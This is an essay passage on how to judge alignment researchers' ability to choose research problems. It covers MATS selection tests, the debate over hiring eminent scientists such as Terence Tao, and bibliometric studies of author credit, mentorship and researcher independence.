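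They also suggested that every fellow should leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, execution speed, communication and independence. This would make references easier to compare, but mentors may have trouble judging each quality separately. In the ratings behind *MATS fellow selection*, mentors scored each fellow on skill in their domain, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The analyst found that a single measure of overall quality accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in all four scores. The analyst attributed this to a halo effect, in which one strong impression raises every score, though good fellows may also be good at everything.

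If so, separate scores for taste and execution would often be nearly the same. Factual questions might work better. A mentor can say who proposed the project, which ideas the fellow dropped, and what the fellow did in a week without a meeting.

Information from before the fellowship is even less reliable. In three cohorts, the analyst could explain 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings from application data. The summary gives a maximum of about 25%, which doesn't match those figures and is another sign that the analysis is a draft. Either way, applications did not predict most of the variation in ratings.

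### Tasks where applicants choose the problem

Neel Nanda's selection process for his MATS stream avoids some of these difficulties. For the August 2025 deadline, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up (*I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*). About 32 people would then do five weeks of paid exploration online, ending in a two-week research sprint in pairs. Nanda would supervise the eight or so with the best sprint projects for twelve weeks in person as they wrote a paper. He kept the five-week phase for the following round, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025).

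The 12-hour task shows Nanda what an applicant does without a supervisor. The applicant picks a question, an approach and each experiment, and decides when to give up on an idea. All applicants have roughly the same amount of time. In a supervised project, the mentor's choices at each of these points are mixed with the fellow's.

Nanda also receives the attempts that didn't work. In the first section's invented example, hidden failures nearly cancelled the evidence from one success. An applicant could try three problems and send in only the best, but anyone who kept to the limit on hours would have less time for each.

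The write-up can show reasoning as well as results. In an earlier round, described on MATS's *AI Interpretability* page, Nanda suggested that applicants show their intuitions about models by stating their initial hypotheses and why they chose their experiments. He was also happy with people who tried many things and interpreted the results afterwards. He wanted curiosity too, but gave it little weight because it is easy to fake and hard to judge from an application.

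Kidd called the task an extreme example of a selection test and said it was extremely good at finding very good people. He said applicants come up with original hypotheses and research directions in those few hours. He gave no figures, and nobody seems to have published work that compared applicants' results on the task with their later independent work.

The choice is also narrower than it sounds. Nanda sets the field, and for an earlier round *MATS Applications* listed research areas that excited him, such as models that produce long chains of reasoning before they answer. Choosing well from somebody else's list still counts as problem selection by Schulman's standard, but an applicant can also do well by guessing what Nanda likes. A task of 12 to 20 hours favours questions that give quick results, which suits Iterators. A Connector who needs months to develop an idea might look ordinary.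 The sprint that decides who gets a place is done in pairs, so it is again hard to tell who chose what.

MATS now tests the two skills separately for a much larger group. In its winter 2027 round, it gave applicants for empirical research one or two standardised assessments covering research taste and technical implementation before mentors reviewed them. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an unsigned analysis, gives figures for a taste test from the summer 2026 round. Among the 393 applicants who took it, taste scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with a combined score for research skills, technical execution and soft skills.

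That is what you would expect if taste and execution were separate skills. But everyone who took the test had already passed a cut on the combined score, which weakens any correlation. A test that measured nothing would also give the same result. The taste test predicted mentors' preferences to some extent. Of the applicants in the top tier, 47% were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 12% of those in the lowest. But the streams may have seen the results before they ranked anyone, and the fellows had only just started when the analysis was done, so no mentor had rated their work.

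Take-home tests are also vulnerable to cheating. The 24 applicants labeled as cheating with AI tools averaged 64 on the taste test, the same as the top tier. A mentor who doubts a written answer can ask the applicant to talk through why they chose one direction over another, which is close to the method the 2024 interviewees recommended for finding Connectors.

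## Hiring distinguished scientists from other fields

Nanda's task is meant to identify good judgement in people who have had little chance to show it. In 2022, members of LessWrong and the EA Forum debated a more expensive idea, paying scientists with outstanding records in other fields to work on alignment. The usual example was Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who has won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

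Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, set out a detailed version, mostly written in 2022. He suggested paying someone like Tao $5 million to work on alignment for a year. Candidates could include Fields medallists, Nobel laureates and anyone leading alignment researchers would want on a "dream team". They would start with a two-week retreat, spending one week reading and one talking to alignment researchers, and those who took to the subject could stay on. Colbourn saw little point in supervising them like junior researchers, since they would be hired for being more capable than their would-be supervisors. The plan therefore relied on them to choose good problems in a field new to them.

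### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against such plans in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points about why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued that in some fields, people can tell right away whether a result is good, so a brilliant researcher soon has achievements that others can verify. A funder looking for proven geniuses will therefore mostly find people from those fields.

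Yudkowsky gave three reasons to doubt that distinguished scientists from other fields would do great alignment work. They might do worse without fast feedback. They had chosen a field where their talent would be easy to see, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. And the particular ability that alignment requires is rare, so any given genius probably lacks it. He seems to have meant the ability to notice a fatal difficulty without anyone else pointing it out, which he said he did not know how to teach.

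Yudkowsky thought that the scientists, once hired, would probably not know where the real difficulties were or be able to tell good work from bad, and neither would the people paying them. If he is right, a mathematician could spend a year on a misguided alignment project without anyone noticing the mistake, whereas a colleague could be expected to find a flaw in a proof.

Yudkowsky conceded that very talented people have better odds than a random person, especially if they are in their twenties, interested and well read on the subject. But he had slightly more hope for large prizes, paid to anyone who had already done good work. With a prize, the funder doesn't have to predict who will choose good problems, but still needs a judge who can recognise a good result. Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky said that the field had no way of doing this.

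### The claim about ability and the claim about choice

One of Yudkowsky's first two reasons could be true and the other false, though they are easy to confuse. The first is about the ability to execute as well as to choose problems, since people may rely on fast feedback for both. The second treats these scientists' choice of field as evidence of what they look for in a problem.

The claim about choice is weak for many of the people on Colbourn's list. Someone who settled on mathematics as a teenager in 1990 did not pass over alignment, because the field hardly existed. What they did after hearing about it would be better evidence. Even then, turning it down could reflect good judgement by Hamming's standard if they saw no reasonable way to attack the problem.

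In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano agreed that researchers in other areas often pick problems because they are tractable or just out of reach, whereas people chose alignment because it was important, and nobody has made sure that it can be solved. A scientist skilled at finding solvable problems might therefore pick the most solvable question near alignment and miss the ones that matter. Yudkowsky complained that most people already in AI safety do this too, working on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper.

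### How much feedback alignment gives

Christiano, unlike Yudkowsky, thought researchers could learn a lot from trial and error before building dangerous systems, because they had small-scale models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability that nobody could yet meet, and open theoretical questions. He worried that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it in time. He argued that this adds much more to the institutional difficulty of the problem than to its scientific difficulty.

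If he is right, a good experimentalist from another field would find much of the work familiar. But Christiano also agreed that some of the highest-level questions would need unusually careful reasoning, because experiments would not settle them in time. This suggests that, among the four levels of choice, skill at choosing experiments and approaches should carry over better than skill at choosing agendas.

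Christiano also argued that in almost every area of research it is much easier to check work than to produce it. He was discussing whether people could check AI systems' proposals, but his argument also counts against Yudkowsky's view that funders couldn't judge what they had paid for. The argument applies best to finished answers. A funder can check a proof more easily than find one, but may still not know whether the theorem helps with alignment.

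Yudkowsky had suggested that nobody else had written such a list because hardly anyone else could. Christiano replied that others had given it less priority. He pointed to a report by his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, which described at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity, about half of them also in Yudkowsky's list. That makes the ability to write such a list look less rare, but the report came from people already working on alignment, so it doesn't show that outsiders have this ability.

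Yudkowsky had also written that he found it hard to expect real alignment work from anyone who had needed a persuasive argument to see the problem. By that standard, recruitment is nearly hopeless, because anyone who needs to be recruited has already failed to meet it. A commenter on Christiano's reply objected that nobody expects climate researchers to have discovered climate change themselves.

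### The best case that good choices carry over

Yudkowsky's point about fast feedback applies more to execution than to choosing problems. Mathematicians can check a proof, but they may not know for years whether the question was worth asking, as Nielsen said of problem-creators in physics. A mathematician who has repeatedly opened up productive areas has therefore made good choices under the slow feedback that worried Yudkowsky. Hamming's argument about repetition also applies, since luck is unlikely to explain several good choices on different subjects.

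On this view, funders should care less about prizes than about a particular kind of record. Colbourn's suggested criteria include several achievements that each changed a field. In one discussion, a participant preferred Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, to Tao because he thought Scholze had spent his career bringing order to unsettled areas of mathematics. Alignment researchers often describe their own field as similarly unsettled.

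A commenter replying to P., a LessWrong user who had drafted an email inviting Tao to work on alignment, suggested the mathematician Maxim Kontsevich because of what he said on a 2014 panel with Tao and others. Kontsevich was the only panelist who thought AI might match human mathematicians within their lifetimes, and he added that working on it might be immoral. This is some evidence that he noticed the issue before it was fashionable, which is closer to what Yudkowsky was looking for than a medal is. But it is only one remark, and it doesn't show whether he would choose good research questions.

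The weak point in this case is that good choices also depend on knowing the subject. A mathematician who senses that a question will lead somewhere has seen hundreds of similar questions succeed or fail. Colbourn accepted that excellence in one field may not carry over to another, and mentioned that the basketball player Michael Jordan never became a top baseball player. He still thought past achievement was the best guide. He also expected newcomers to learn enough from about a week of reading, because the field was so young. But a young field has few successful examples to show them what a good question looks like.

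One of Colbourn's readers cited the Manhattan Project and the wartime work on the Enigma cipher as cases where gathering exceptional people had worked, but noted that selection effects might explain this. Both cases are better evidence about execution than about choice of problems, because governments had already decided to build a bomb and read German messages, and everyone could tell whether a bomb exploded or a message made sense.

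### What $5 million buys

Yudkowsky concedes that a genius has better odds but doesn't say how much better, and the price worth paying depends on that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ordinary recruit in 1,000 makes a core contribution to alignment and that each recruit costs $200,000. Then $5 million pays for 25 recruits and about a 2.5% chance of at least one contribution. To match that, a genius who costs $5 million has to be about 25 times as likely to contribute as an ordinary recruit.

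This assumes that unsuccessful researchers do no harm. In *On AGI Ruin*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the same two options and thought the 25 ordinary hires might be worse than nothing, because he believed much supposed safety work speeds up dangerous AI. A genius chosen for understanding how hard the problem is might at least avoid making things worse. But he also saw a danger that a brilliant newcomer would work out how to build more powerful AI and share the method. He called this the real crux and did not know which side was right.

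Mowshowitz also saw a problem with the prizes Yudkowsky preferred. A researcher who attempts something very difficult will most likely fail and receive nothing, so a prize gives them little reason to try. Rewarding serious attempts that fail would require judges who can recognise them, and such judges are scarce.

Colbourn's main answer to Yudkowsky was that somebody should run the experiment, but the result would be hard to interpret. A commenter on *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a post about a similar plan, expected 1,000 researchers to come up with 1,000 reasons for thinking they had solved alignment, without grasping what was hard about it. He thought the plan needed a problem specified well enough that nobody could argue their way around it. Colbourn proposed having alignment experts pick the fellows, which helps with choosing people, but someone would still have to judge their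 work.

### Paying people to change problems

Yudkowsky said that MIRI would gladly pay Tao if Tao wanted to work on alignment. But every adviser Yudkowsky asked had told him that you can't pay people at that level to work on problems that don't interest them. He said that offers to university professors had not worked particularly well either.

Participants in P.'s thread and Colbourn's proposal offered two counterexamples. Abhinav Kumar, who co-authored the solution to the famous sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, left an associate professorship at MIT for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists, though Colbourn noted that all of them still worked on subjects close to their earlier research. The Huawei cases suggest that an employer can hire such people more easily than it can redirect them. Kumar changed subject, but nobody in these discussions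 knew how much the money had mattered.

P. drafted an email telling Tao that the problem was extremely important and urgent. Several readers thought he would take it for crank mail, and one said the only way to interest him was to state a mathematical problem in a form he might want to solve. Colbourn likewise considered asking a university to prepare problems that would attract top people. This may be the most practical way to recruit them, but whoever writes the problem has already chosen it, so the recruits work as what Shah calls research contributors and don't need to choose problems well.

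### Evidence from people who have moved

Employers' experience suggests that skill in execution carries over to a new field better than skill in choosing problems. In 2024, yams and colleagues reported that hiring Connectors from outside AI safety was "nearly impossible", because the best way to learn to reason about the subject is to spend a lot of time doing it. Hiring Iterators from outside was easier, although they could need six months or more of further training. Almost all Iterators had first proven themselves in another field, often as highly productive engineers. These findings come from interviews about the general pool of applicants, so someone with an exceptional record might do better.

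Nanda thinks research taste from other fields often translates poorly and can come with counterproductive habits. He also thinks people tend to gain conviction well before their intuitions are reliable. That could be a particular problem for distinguished scientists, whose confidence was justified in their old field. He bases these views on mentoring people who were mostly early in their careers. LessWrong's wiki entry on research taste lists a related 2024 post by the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, "Some (problematic) aesthetics of what constitutes good work in academia".

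Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, is the clearest case of an established scientist accepting such an offer. In 2022 he said that it would take an absorbing technical problem to get him to work on alignment. Commenters on his blog then asked him what it would take, Jan Leike at OpenAI made him an offer, and he announced that he would spend a year there. Aaronson had known about alignment for a long time, so his case is little evidence of how people who have never considered it would respond. His main project at OpenAI was watermarking, which leaves a statistical signal in a language model's text so that software can later recognise it. The problem was well defined and suited his background, but it was not closely related to the difficulties on Yudkowsky's list.

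Colbourn could not find an organisation willing to run even the two-week retreat. By the time he published the proposal, he thought a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI was more urgent. In a 2024 reply to a comment, he said the plan might be less necessary now that governments' AI safety institutes were attracting top talent, but this evidence is anecdotal, as he gave no names or numbers. To learn whether skill at choosing problems carries over to a new field, a funder would need to know which established scientists moved, whether they chose their own first questions, and how many of those questions other alignment researchers later took up.

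## What studies of scientists show about author credits and independence

No one seems to have collected such records for alignment, and the cases so far come from a handful of teams. Researchers who study science have much larger samples, mostly from biology and medicine. Some have used author lists and contribution statements to study who does what on a paper. Others have looked at how scientists fare without their mentor or an eminent colleague. Several measured something close to the difference between problem selection and execution, though none set out to separate the two.

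### How teams write contribution statements

Scientific articles began as letters from one person, who claimed credit for everything in them. Groups now write most articles. *Documenting contributions to scholarly articles using CRediT and tenzing* warns that the rules for ordering authors' names are often unwritten and can differ between laboratories. Readers who don't know who did what may give far too much credit to the senior author. Many journals now encourage or require a contribution statement, which the lead or corresponding author usually supplies.

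Some journals use CRediT, a standard list of roles. According to *Appointment and Promotion of Faculty in Medical and Dental Institutions*, its 14 roles include conceptualization, methodology, software, investigation, formal analysis, supervision, funding and writing. Because conceptualization is its own role, the list comes close to separating the choice of a question from the work of answering it.

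Sometimes the contribution list shows that the first author did not think of the project, at least by the team's own account. Wassermann, Bussi and colleagues, in *How can environmental fecal sampling support Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance in wild carnivores?*, studied whether droppings could help to track a tapeworm. Their statement credits only the last of the 14 authors, Gereon Schares, with conceptualization. Josefine Wassermann, the first author, is credited with methodology, investigation, formal analysis and editing.

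Other contribution statements don't show who thought of the study. *Supranutritional phytase and dietary phosphorus effects on White Leghorns* (Horn, Vieira and colleagues), which tested a feed enzyme on hens, credits each of its first three authors with conception and design in almost identical wording. The statement would read the same whether the three thought of the study together or one thought of it and the other two came to the first meeting.

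*TMTC4 is a hair cell–specific human deafness gene* includes an unusually frank statement about how the team decided the author order. Two people share first place, one from a human genetics group and one from a mouse group, and the one from the mouse group is listed first because animal work made up more than half of the study. Three people share last place, and the one listed last oversaw the whole study and held the main grant. So the order depended on how much work each group did and on who was in charge. The statement credits the initial design to both first authors and all three last authors, so neither the statement nor the order shows who came up with the question.

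In *Authorship and contribution disclosures*, Sauermann and Haeussler (2017) studied how researchers use contribution statements by surveying more than 6,000 corresponding authors and comparing author order with the statements in over 12,000 articles. Georgia Tech's *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing* reports that the two often did not match. Researchers found the statements helpful for learning which skills each person brought, but still relied on author order to judge who did most of the work and deserved most of the credit. Only a minority found the statements more useful than the order.

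They also checked ten of the most prominent journals. Two gave authors a standard template, and one required them to say how much each person had contributed. Another collected statements but did not routinely publish them.

Most contribution statements list types of work without amounts, so a person who spent a year on the experiments and a person who helped for an afternoon may both appear under "investigation". They also leave out how much each contribution mattered. Sauermann and Haeussler thought differences in importance could explain why some teams give the prominent author positions to people who did the empirical work, and others to people who supplied the concepts.

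"Conception" is also vague, because it can refer to any of the four levels of choice: the agenda, the project, the approach or a clever control experiment. People also write these statements after they know that the project worked, when a share of the credit for the idea is worth having. In the survey *Authorship decision-making in the field of orthopedic surgery and sports medicine*, 67% of respondents agreed that these statements do not prevent honorary authorship, which means listing someone who did not earn a place.

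Sauermann and Haeussler surveyed corresponding authors, who often wrote the contribution statement themselves, so the survey mostly reflects the view of those in charge. A mismatch between author order and the statement also doesn't show which of the two is wrong. The result is still a good reason not to rely on either alone. This probably applies even more to alignment research, because many alignment papers have no contribution statement and at least one OpenAI team drew part of its author order at random.

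### What a name's position predicts

Author order gives some information about who did what. *Task specialization across research careers* (Robinson-Garcia, Costas and colleagues, 2020) analysed contribution statements from medical and life-science papers in the PLOS journals, which asked authors to tick standard categories. On papers with at least three authors, first authors reported doing nearly everything except supplying materials and tools. Last authors mostly reported conceiving and designing the experiments and writing the paper, and less often performing experiments. Middle authors did less of the designing and writing and supplied more of the resources.

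Studies of single fields broadly agree. *Author contributions to ecological publications* reports that most lead authors in ecology wrote the paper and helped develop the idea, collect the data and analyse them. In the orthopaedics survey of 479 studies, the last author had provided the concept, supervision and overall responsibility in 61% of cases. In 4%, the last author was the most senior member of the group and had contributed nothing. Some fields don't order names by contribution. Economists, for example, usually list authors alphabetically, as *And the credit goes to …* notes.

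Where author order reflects contribution, first authorship is mainly evidence of execution, as it is in machine learning. It is weak evidence of who chose the problem, because first authors tend to report contributing to every part of the work. Last authorship is better evidence of choosing the problem, but it also reflects seniority, funding and supervision.

The PLOS categories don't reliably show who had the idea, because one box covered anyone who had "conceived and designed the experiments". Both a professor who thought of the question and a student who worked out how to test it could tick that box. PLOS adopted the finer CRediT roles only in 2016, after the period that Robinson-Garcia and colleagues studied. They also found a correlation of 0.71 between conceiving the experiments and writing the paper. Because the same people tended to do both, it is even harder to tell a good idea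 from a good account of it.

### Leading, specialised and supporting careers

Robinson-Garcia and colleagues then followed whole careers. They trained a statistical model on 70,694 PLOS papers by 347,136 authors. For each author of a paper, the model estimates the probability that they did each of five things: conceived and designed the experiments, performed them, analysed the data, contributed materials or tools, and wrote the paper. It uses seven facts, including the author's position in the author list, the number of authors, the years since the author's first publication, and how much they publish a year. In tests on papers held back from training, the model was wrong about 6% to 8% of the time.

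The team then applied the model to more than 6 million publications by 222,925 of the authors and looked for typical profiles at each career stage, finding three. Leaders do a lot of conceiving and writing but perform few experiments. Specialised researchers mostly perform experiments and analyse data. Supporting researchers score fairly low on everything. The table gives the share of each type who went on to the next career stage, counting from the first publication.

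| Type | From under 5 years to the 5–15 stage | From 5–15 years to the 15–30 stage | From 15–30 years to 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | No such type | 84% | 37% |
| Specialised | 93% | 30% | 1% |
| Supporting | 83% | 16% | 2% |

These results don't show that people who choose problems have lasting careers and people who execute them do not. The model infers roles partly from seniority, productivity and author position, so "leader" is partly another name for someone already senior and prolific. The sample also mixes people of all ages, and the publication data ended in 2017, so anyone who first published after 1987 could not yet have reached 30 years. Someone six years into a career is more likely to be doing bench work than someone fourteen years in, and also had less time to reach the next stage before the data ended. This may explain part of the gap between leaders and the rest.

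Of the scientists who lasted 30 years, 98% had started out as specialised, but so had about 85% of all junior researchers, so the difference is smaller than the first figure suggests. The finding does show that people who later lead usually begin by doing experiments. A junior record that consists mostly of execution is therefore no evidence against someone's judgement about problems.

Counts of author positions can mislead anyone reading a CV. Between 5 and 15 years into their careers, specialised researchers were first author on 36% of their papers and leaders on 32%, so counting first-author papers would wrongly rank specialised researchers above leaders. Last-author papers separated the two types better, with leaders last on 32% and specialised researchers on about 16%. After 15 years, last-author papers no longer helped distinguish leaders, who were last on 36% of their papers, from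 supporting researchers, who were last on 35%.

Women were less often leaders. In the 5–15 year stage, 43% of men and 27% of women had the leader profile, and more of the women were specialised. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues suspect bias in how careers develop. If laboratories assign work unevenly, a committee that looks only for leading roles will repeat the unevenness, because people can't show that they choose problems well in jobs that don't let them choose.

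The study separates conceiving from performing better than author order does, but only within the limits of the PLOS categories. The career types only correlate with that difference, and they probably won't carry over well to alignment. The model classified no one as a leader in the first five years of a career, a period that covers most or all of many alignment careers. Neel Nanda was pursuing his own question about grokking about two years after his first degree. Life scientists usually need a laboratory, a grant and several years of training before they can do the equivalent. A model trained on life scientists' papers would probably label Nanda a junior specialist because of the date of his first publication.

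### Output after an eminent collaborator dies

Contribution statements record what a team agreed to say. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examines what happens to scientists' output when an eminent co-author suddenly dies, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's account.

The economists began with 10,349 elite life scientists, chosen for funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Of these, 248 had died between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger and while still doing research. Dropping 136 whose deaths colleagues could have expected left 112, who had 5,267 co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools. The economists paired nearly all of the co-authors with a similar scientist whose eminent collaborator had not died, and compared the two groups' output before and after the death. To allow for quality,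 they gave papers in frequently cited journals more weight.

After a scientist died, the co-authors' output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The fall became clear only after three or four years. The economists still found a smaller fall when they excluded papers written with the dead scientist, so the loss of joint papers doesn't fully explain it.

There were three main explanations to test:

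- The co-authors had lost someone with skills they needed. In that case close and recent collaborators should have suffered much more than others. They suffered slightly more, but the differences were small and could have been chance. On average, more than nine years had passed since the last joint paper, so most of these partnerships were no longer active.
- The co-authors had lost someone who could get them grants or introductions. But Azoulay and colleagues found no larger fall among co-authors of scientists who sat on funding panels, and no clear one among co-authors of the best-connected scientists. Former trainees did not do worse either, and if anything did better.
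- The co-authors had lost a source of ideas. This fitted best. The economists compared the subject headings on each pair's separate papers and found that output fell more when the two had worked on similar topics. It also fell more when the dead scientist's work was heavily cited.

They concluded that the co-authors had belonged to an "invisible college", a loose group with shared interests, and had lost the person whose ideas kept it going.

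This is the best evidence here that scientists rely on other people's ideas even for papers that don't carry those people's names. But "ideas" covers more than problem selection. An eminent colleague may suggest a question, or may hear about a plan and say that the second step will never work, and the data would look the same either way. The other explanations also aren't fully ruled out, since a difference too small to detect may still exist. The result for former trainees is awkward for the ideas explanation too, because one might expect them to have relied on the dead scientist's ideas more than most.

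The estimate also depended on which scientists were included. A 2007 draft covered 137 scientists and estimated a fall of 8% to 18%, and a 2008 draft covered 161 and estimated a fall of 5% to 10%. The published figure is the most trustworthy of the three because it covers only sudden deaths.

An average fall of 5% to 8% is too small to help a committee judge one candidate. Someone who publishes four papers a year would lose about one paper every three to five years, and ordinary variation would hide that loss. On average, the co-authors kept at least nine-tenths of their output. They were established scientists who averaged 88 papers each, and most had won a major federal grant of their own. The study excludes students and postdoctoral researchers who had not yet joined a faculty, and they probably depend much more on their mentors' ideas.

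In a follow-up, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the fields of 452 eminent scientists after those scientists died. Collaborators published far fewer papers in those fields. Everyone else published 8.6% more, and the additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these papers came from people new to the field. One plausible reading is that an eminent scientist sets the agenda for collaborators and, perhaps unintentionally, discourages people who would have chosen different questions. If so, some newcomers already had good ideas about the field that their earlier records would not have shown.

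Alignment has nothing like this sample. The nearest equivalent is a senior researcher leaving a team, as Paul Christiano did at OpenAI in 2021. That is much weaker evidence than a sudden death, because people choose when to leave, often go when a project is ending, and keep talking to their old colleagues. A fall that takes three or four years to appear would also be hard to notice in a field where teams change projects and tools every few months. But a committee can still ask whether one person's work kept its direction and quality after the main source of ideas had gone.

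### Protégés who leave their mentors' topics

Most people leave a mentor because their training ends. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) used databases of who trained whom to study nearly 40,000 scientists and 1,167,518 papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, with data starting in 1960.

Good mentors seem to matter a lot. Chemistry World quotes Uzzi as saying that scientists whose mentors later won a prize were two to four times as likely to have a "superstar career". He defined a superstar as someone who won a prize, joined the National Academy of Sciences and ranked in the top quarter of their field for citations. The mentor's prize came after the training, so its prestige can't explain the advantage, though future winners may already have been well known and able to pick the best students. According to *Mentorship, memory,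 and honor*, the study's models explain 34% to 44% of the variation in protégés' success.

The successful protégés later had their greatest impact when they worked on topics other than their mentor's, and they wrote only a small fraction of their papers with the mentor. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight that protégés have to take the mentor's unwritten know-how and use it to do something new. On this view, protégés learn execution, and perhaps taste, from their mentors but have to choose problems themselves.

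That is one possible explanation of the correlation. Another is that the strongest protégés get their own laboratories and money, while weaker ones stay on the mentor's grants. Leaving the mentor's topics would then be correlated with success even if it contributed nothing to it. The new topic may also have been somebody else's choice. For example, a young scientist might switch to cancer research because the department that hired them needed a cancer researcher.

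A study by Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, seems to point the other way. They studied 18,856 biomedical researchers, mainly in neuroscience, who had trained both as doctoral students and as postdoctoral researchers. They defined success as going on to train at least one student or postdoctoral researcher. Trainees were more likely to succeed if their publications were more similar to those of each mentor, but less likely if the two mentors' publications resembled each other.

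The two studies can both be right, because they measured different kinds of success. Ma and colleagues looked at fame, and Liénard and colleagues looked at getting a stable enough position to run a group. Staying close to one's mentors may help a scientist get that position, and moving away from them may help later. The result about dissimilar mentors also fits the idea that good problems often lie where two lines of work meet. A trainee who connects the two mentors' work has made a choice that neither mentor made, although judged by topic alone the result would look close to both.

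Of the studies here, Ma and colleagues' comes closest to testing problem selection on a large scale, since a change of topic means that somebody chose a new one. But it doesn't show who chose the topic, and the results it measures also depend on execution. The study would be hard to repeat in alignment for now. Prizes and academy memberships take decades to earn, and alignment has no record of who mentored whom that compares with those in chemistry or physics. Many alignment researchers have also had several mentors for a few months each, as MATS fellows do, so it isn't obvious whose topics they would have to leave. The broad lesson, that work outside the mentor's topic is better evidence of a researcher's own choices, is more likely to hold.

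### A score for independence

Evaluators already check for independence, but their methods are crude. The European Research Council's grants for young scientists require at least one publication without the doctoral supervisor. Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2019), in *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data*, point out that a supervisor who knows the rule can stay off a paper's author list. They also cite evidence that reviewers have judged women dependent on their supervisors but men in the same position independent. They wanted a measure that is harder to manipulate and treats everyone alike.

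They define an independent researcher as someone with the freedom to decide what problem to work on and how, which is close to what problem selection means here. They then measure four things about a researcher and the former supervisor:

- **I₁, the supervisor's centrality.** This shows how well the supervisor is connected to the important people among the researcher's co-authors. The researcher scores 1 by definition. A supervisor who also scores near 1 is at the heart of the network, and one near 0 is at its edge.
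- **I₂, the supervisor's clustering.** Take everyone in the researcher's network who has written with the supervisor, and find what fraction of the possible pairs have written with each other. A high value means that the supervisor belongs to one tight corner of the network.
- **I₃, own papers.** The fraction of the researcher's papers that don't have the supervisor as a co-author.
- **I₄, own topics.** The fraction of the researcher's topics on which the supervisor has not worked.

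To find the topics, they group papers that cite the same sources. The similarity of two papers is the number of references they share, divided by the square root of the product of their numbers of references. If one paper has 36 references, another has 25, and they share 6, the similarity is 6/√(36 × 25) = 6/30 = 0.2. A computer then sorts the papers into clusters, and each cluster counts as a topic. The overall score is

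independence = [(1 − I₁) + I₂ + I₃ + 2 × I₄] / 4

Centrality counts in reverse because a central supervisor is a sign of dependence.

Now take an invented researcher, Lena, nine years after her doctorate. She has written 16 papers, 4 of them with her supervisor, so I₃ = 12/16 = 0.75. Her papers fall into five topics, and the supervisor has worked on three, so I₄ = 2/5 = 0.4. The supervisor has written with Lena and with three colleagues from her old group. Those four people make six possible pairs. Lena has written with all three colleagues, and two of the colleagues have written with each other, so I₂ = 4/6 = 0.67. Since then she has found eight new collaborators, who have all written with one another but never with anyone from the old group. For this network, a computer gives the supervisor a centrality of 0.18. Lena's score is

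[(1 − 0.18) + 0.67 + 0.75 + 2 × 0.4] / 4 = 3.04/4 = 0.76

Van den Besselaar and Sandström tried the score on four real scientists whose research managers had considered them very promising. The scientists formed two pairs, each from a single speciality. In each pair, one became a professor and the other left for industry.

| Researcher | I₁ | I₂ | I₃ | I₄ | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
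| RC | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.89 | Professor |
| RA | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.76 | Professor |
| Lena (invented) | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.76 | |
| RD | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.33 | Industry |
| RB | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.13 | Industry |

The two who left academia had more citations than the two who became professors, so citations would have predicted the outcomes wrongly. The score predicted them correctly, but with only two pairs, a score that measured nothing would get both right a quarter of the time. Leaving for industry also isn't a failure, and may have been what the person wanted. Van den Besselaar and Sandström present the result as a proof of concept and recommend testing the score on a large sample.

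A quarter of RD's papers had neither supervisor as an author, which would satisfy the European Research Council. Yet all of those papers were on topics that a supervisor had already worked on for years. To tell whether someone has started to choose their own problems, a reader should therefore look at the topics of the papers written without the mentor, not just count them.

The formula's designers doubled the weight of I₄ because it only reached 0.5 in their four cases, but by their definition it can reach 1, which allows scores as high as 1.25. The formula can also penalise someone for being right. If Lena's supervisor had followed her into both of her new topics, I₄ would drop to zero and her score to 0.56, although she had led the way. Van den Besselaar and Sandström know about this problem and check who published on the topic first.

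A more serious weakness is that the score only measures distance from one person. If Lena's employer had set the question for all 12 of the later papers, her score would still be 0.76. Van den Besselaar and Sandström suggest repeating the calculation for every frequent co-author from the early career. That would detect a boss who co-authors the papers, but not a manager who picks the projects and leaves their name off. The score is thus a sign that the supervisor did not choose the problem, which is weaker than evidence that the researcher did. It also doesn't measure the quality of the work, so it needs to be used with a measure that does.

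In alignment, this score would often be nonsense. Suppose someone is two years into a career and all their papers have the same authors, including the mentor. Everyone in this network has written with everyone else, so the mentor's centrality and clustering are both 1, while own papers and own topics are both 0. The score is (0 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25, about twice RB's, even though this person has never published without the mentor. Van den Besselaar and Sandström warn that the method fails where everyone is on every paper, and large teams in AI companies come close to that. Young fields also have few sources to cite, so papers on different questions may share many references and be grouped into one topic. Their data came from Web of Science, a database of journals and conference papers, whereas much alignment research appears on forums and company websites.

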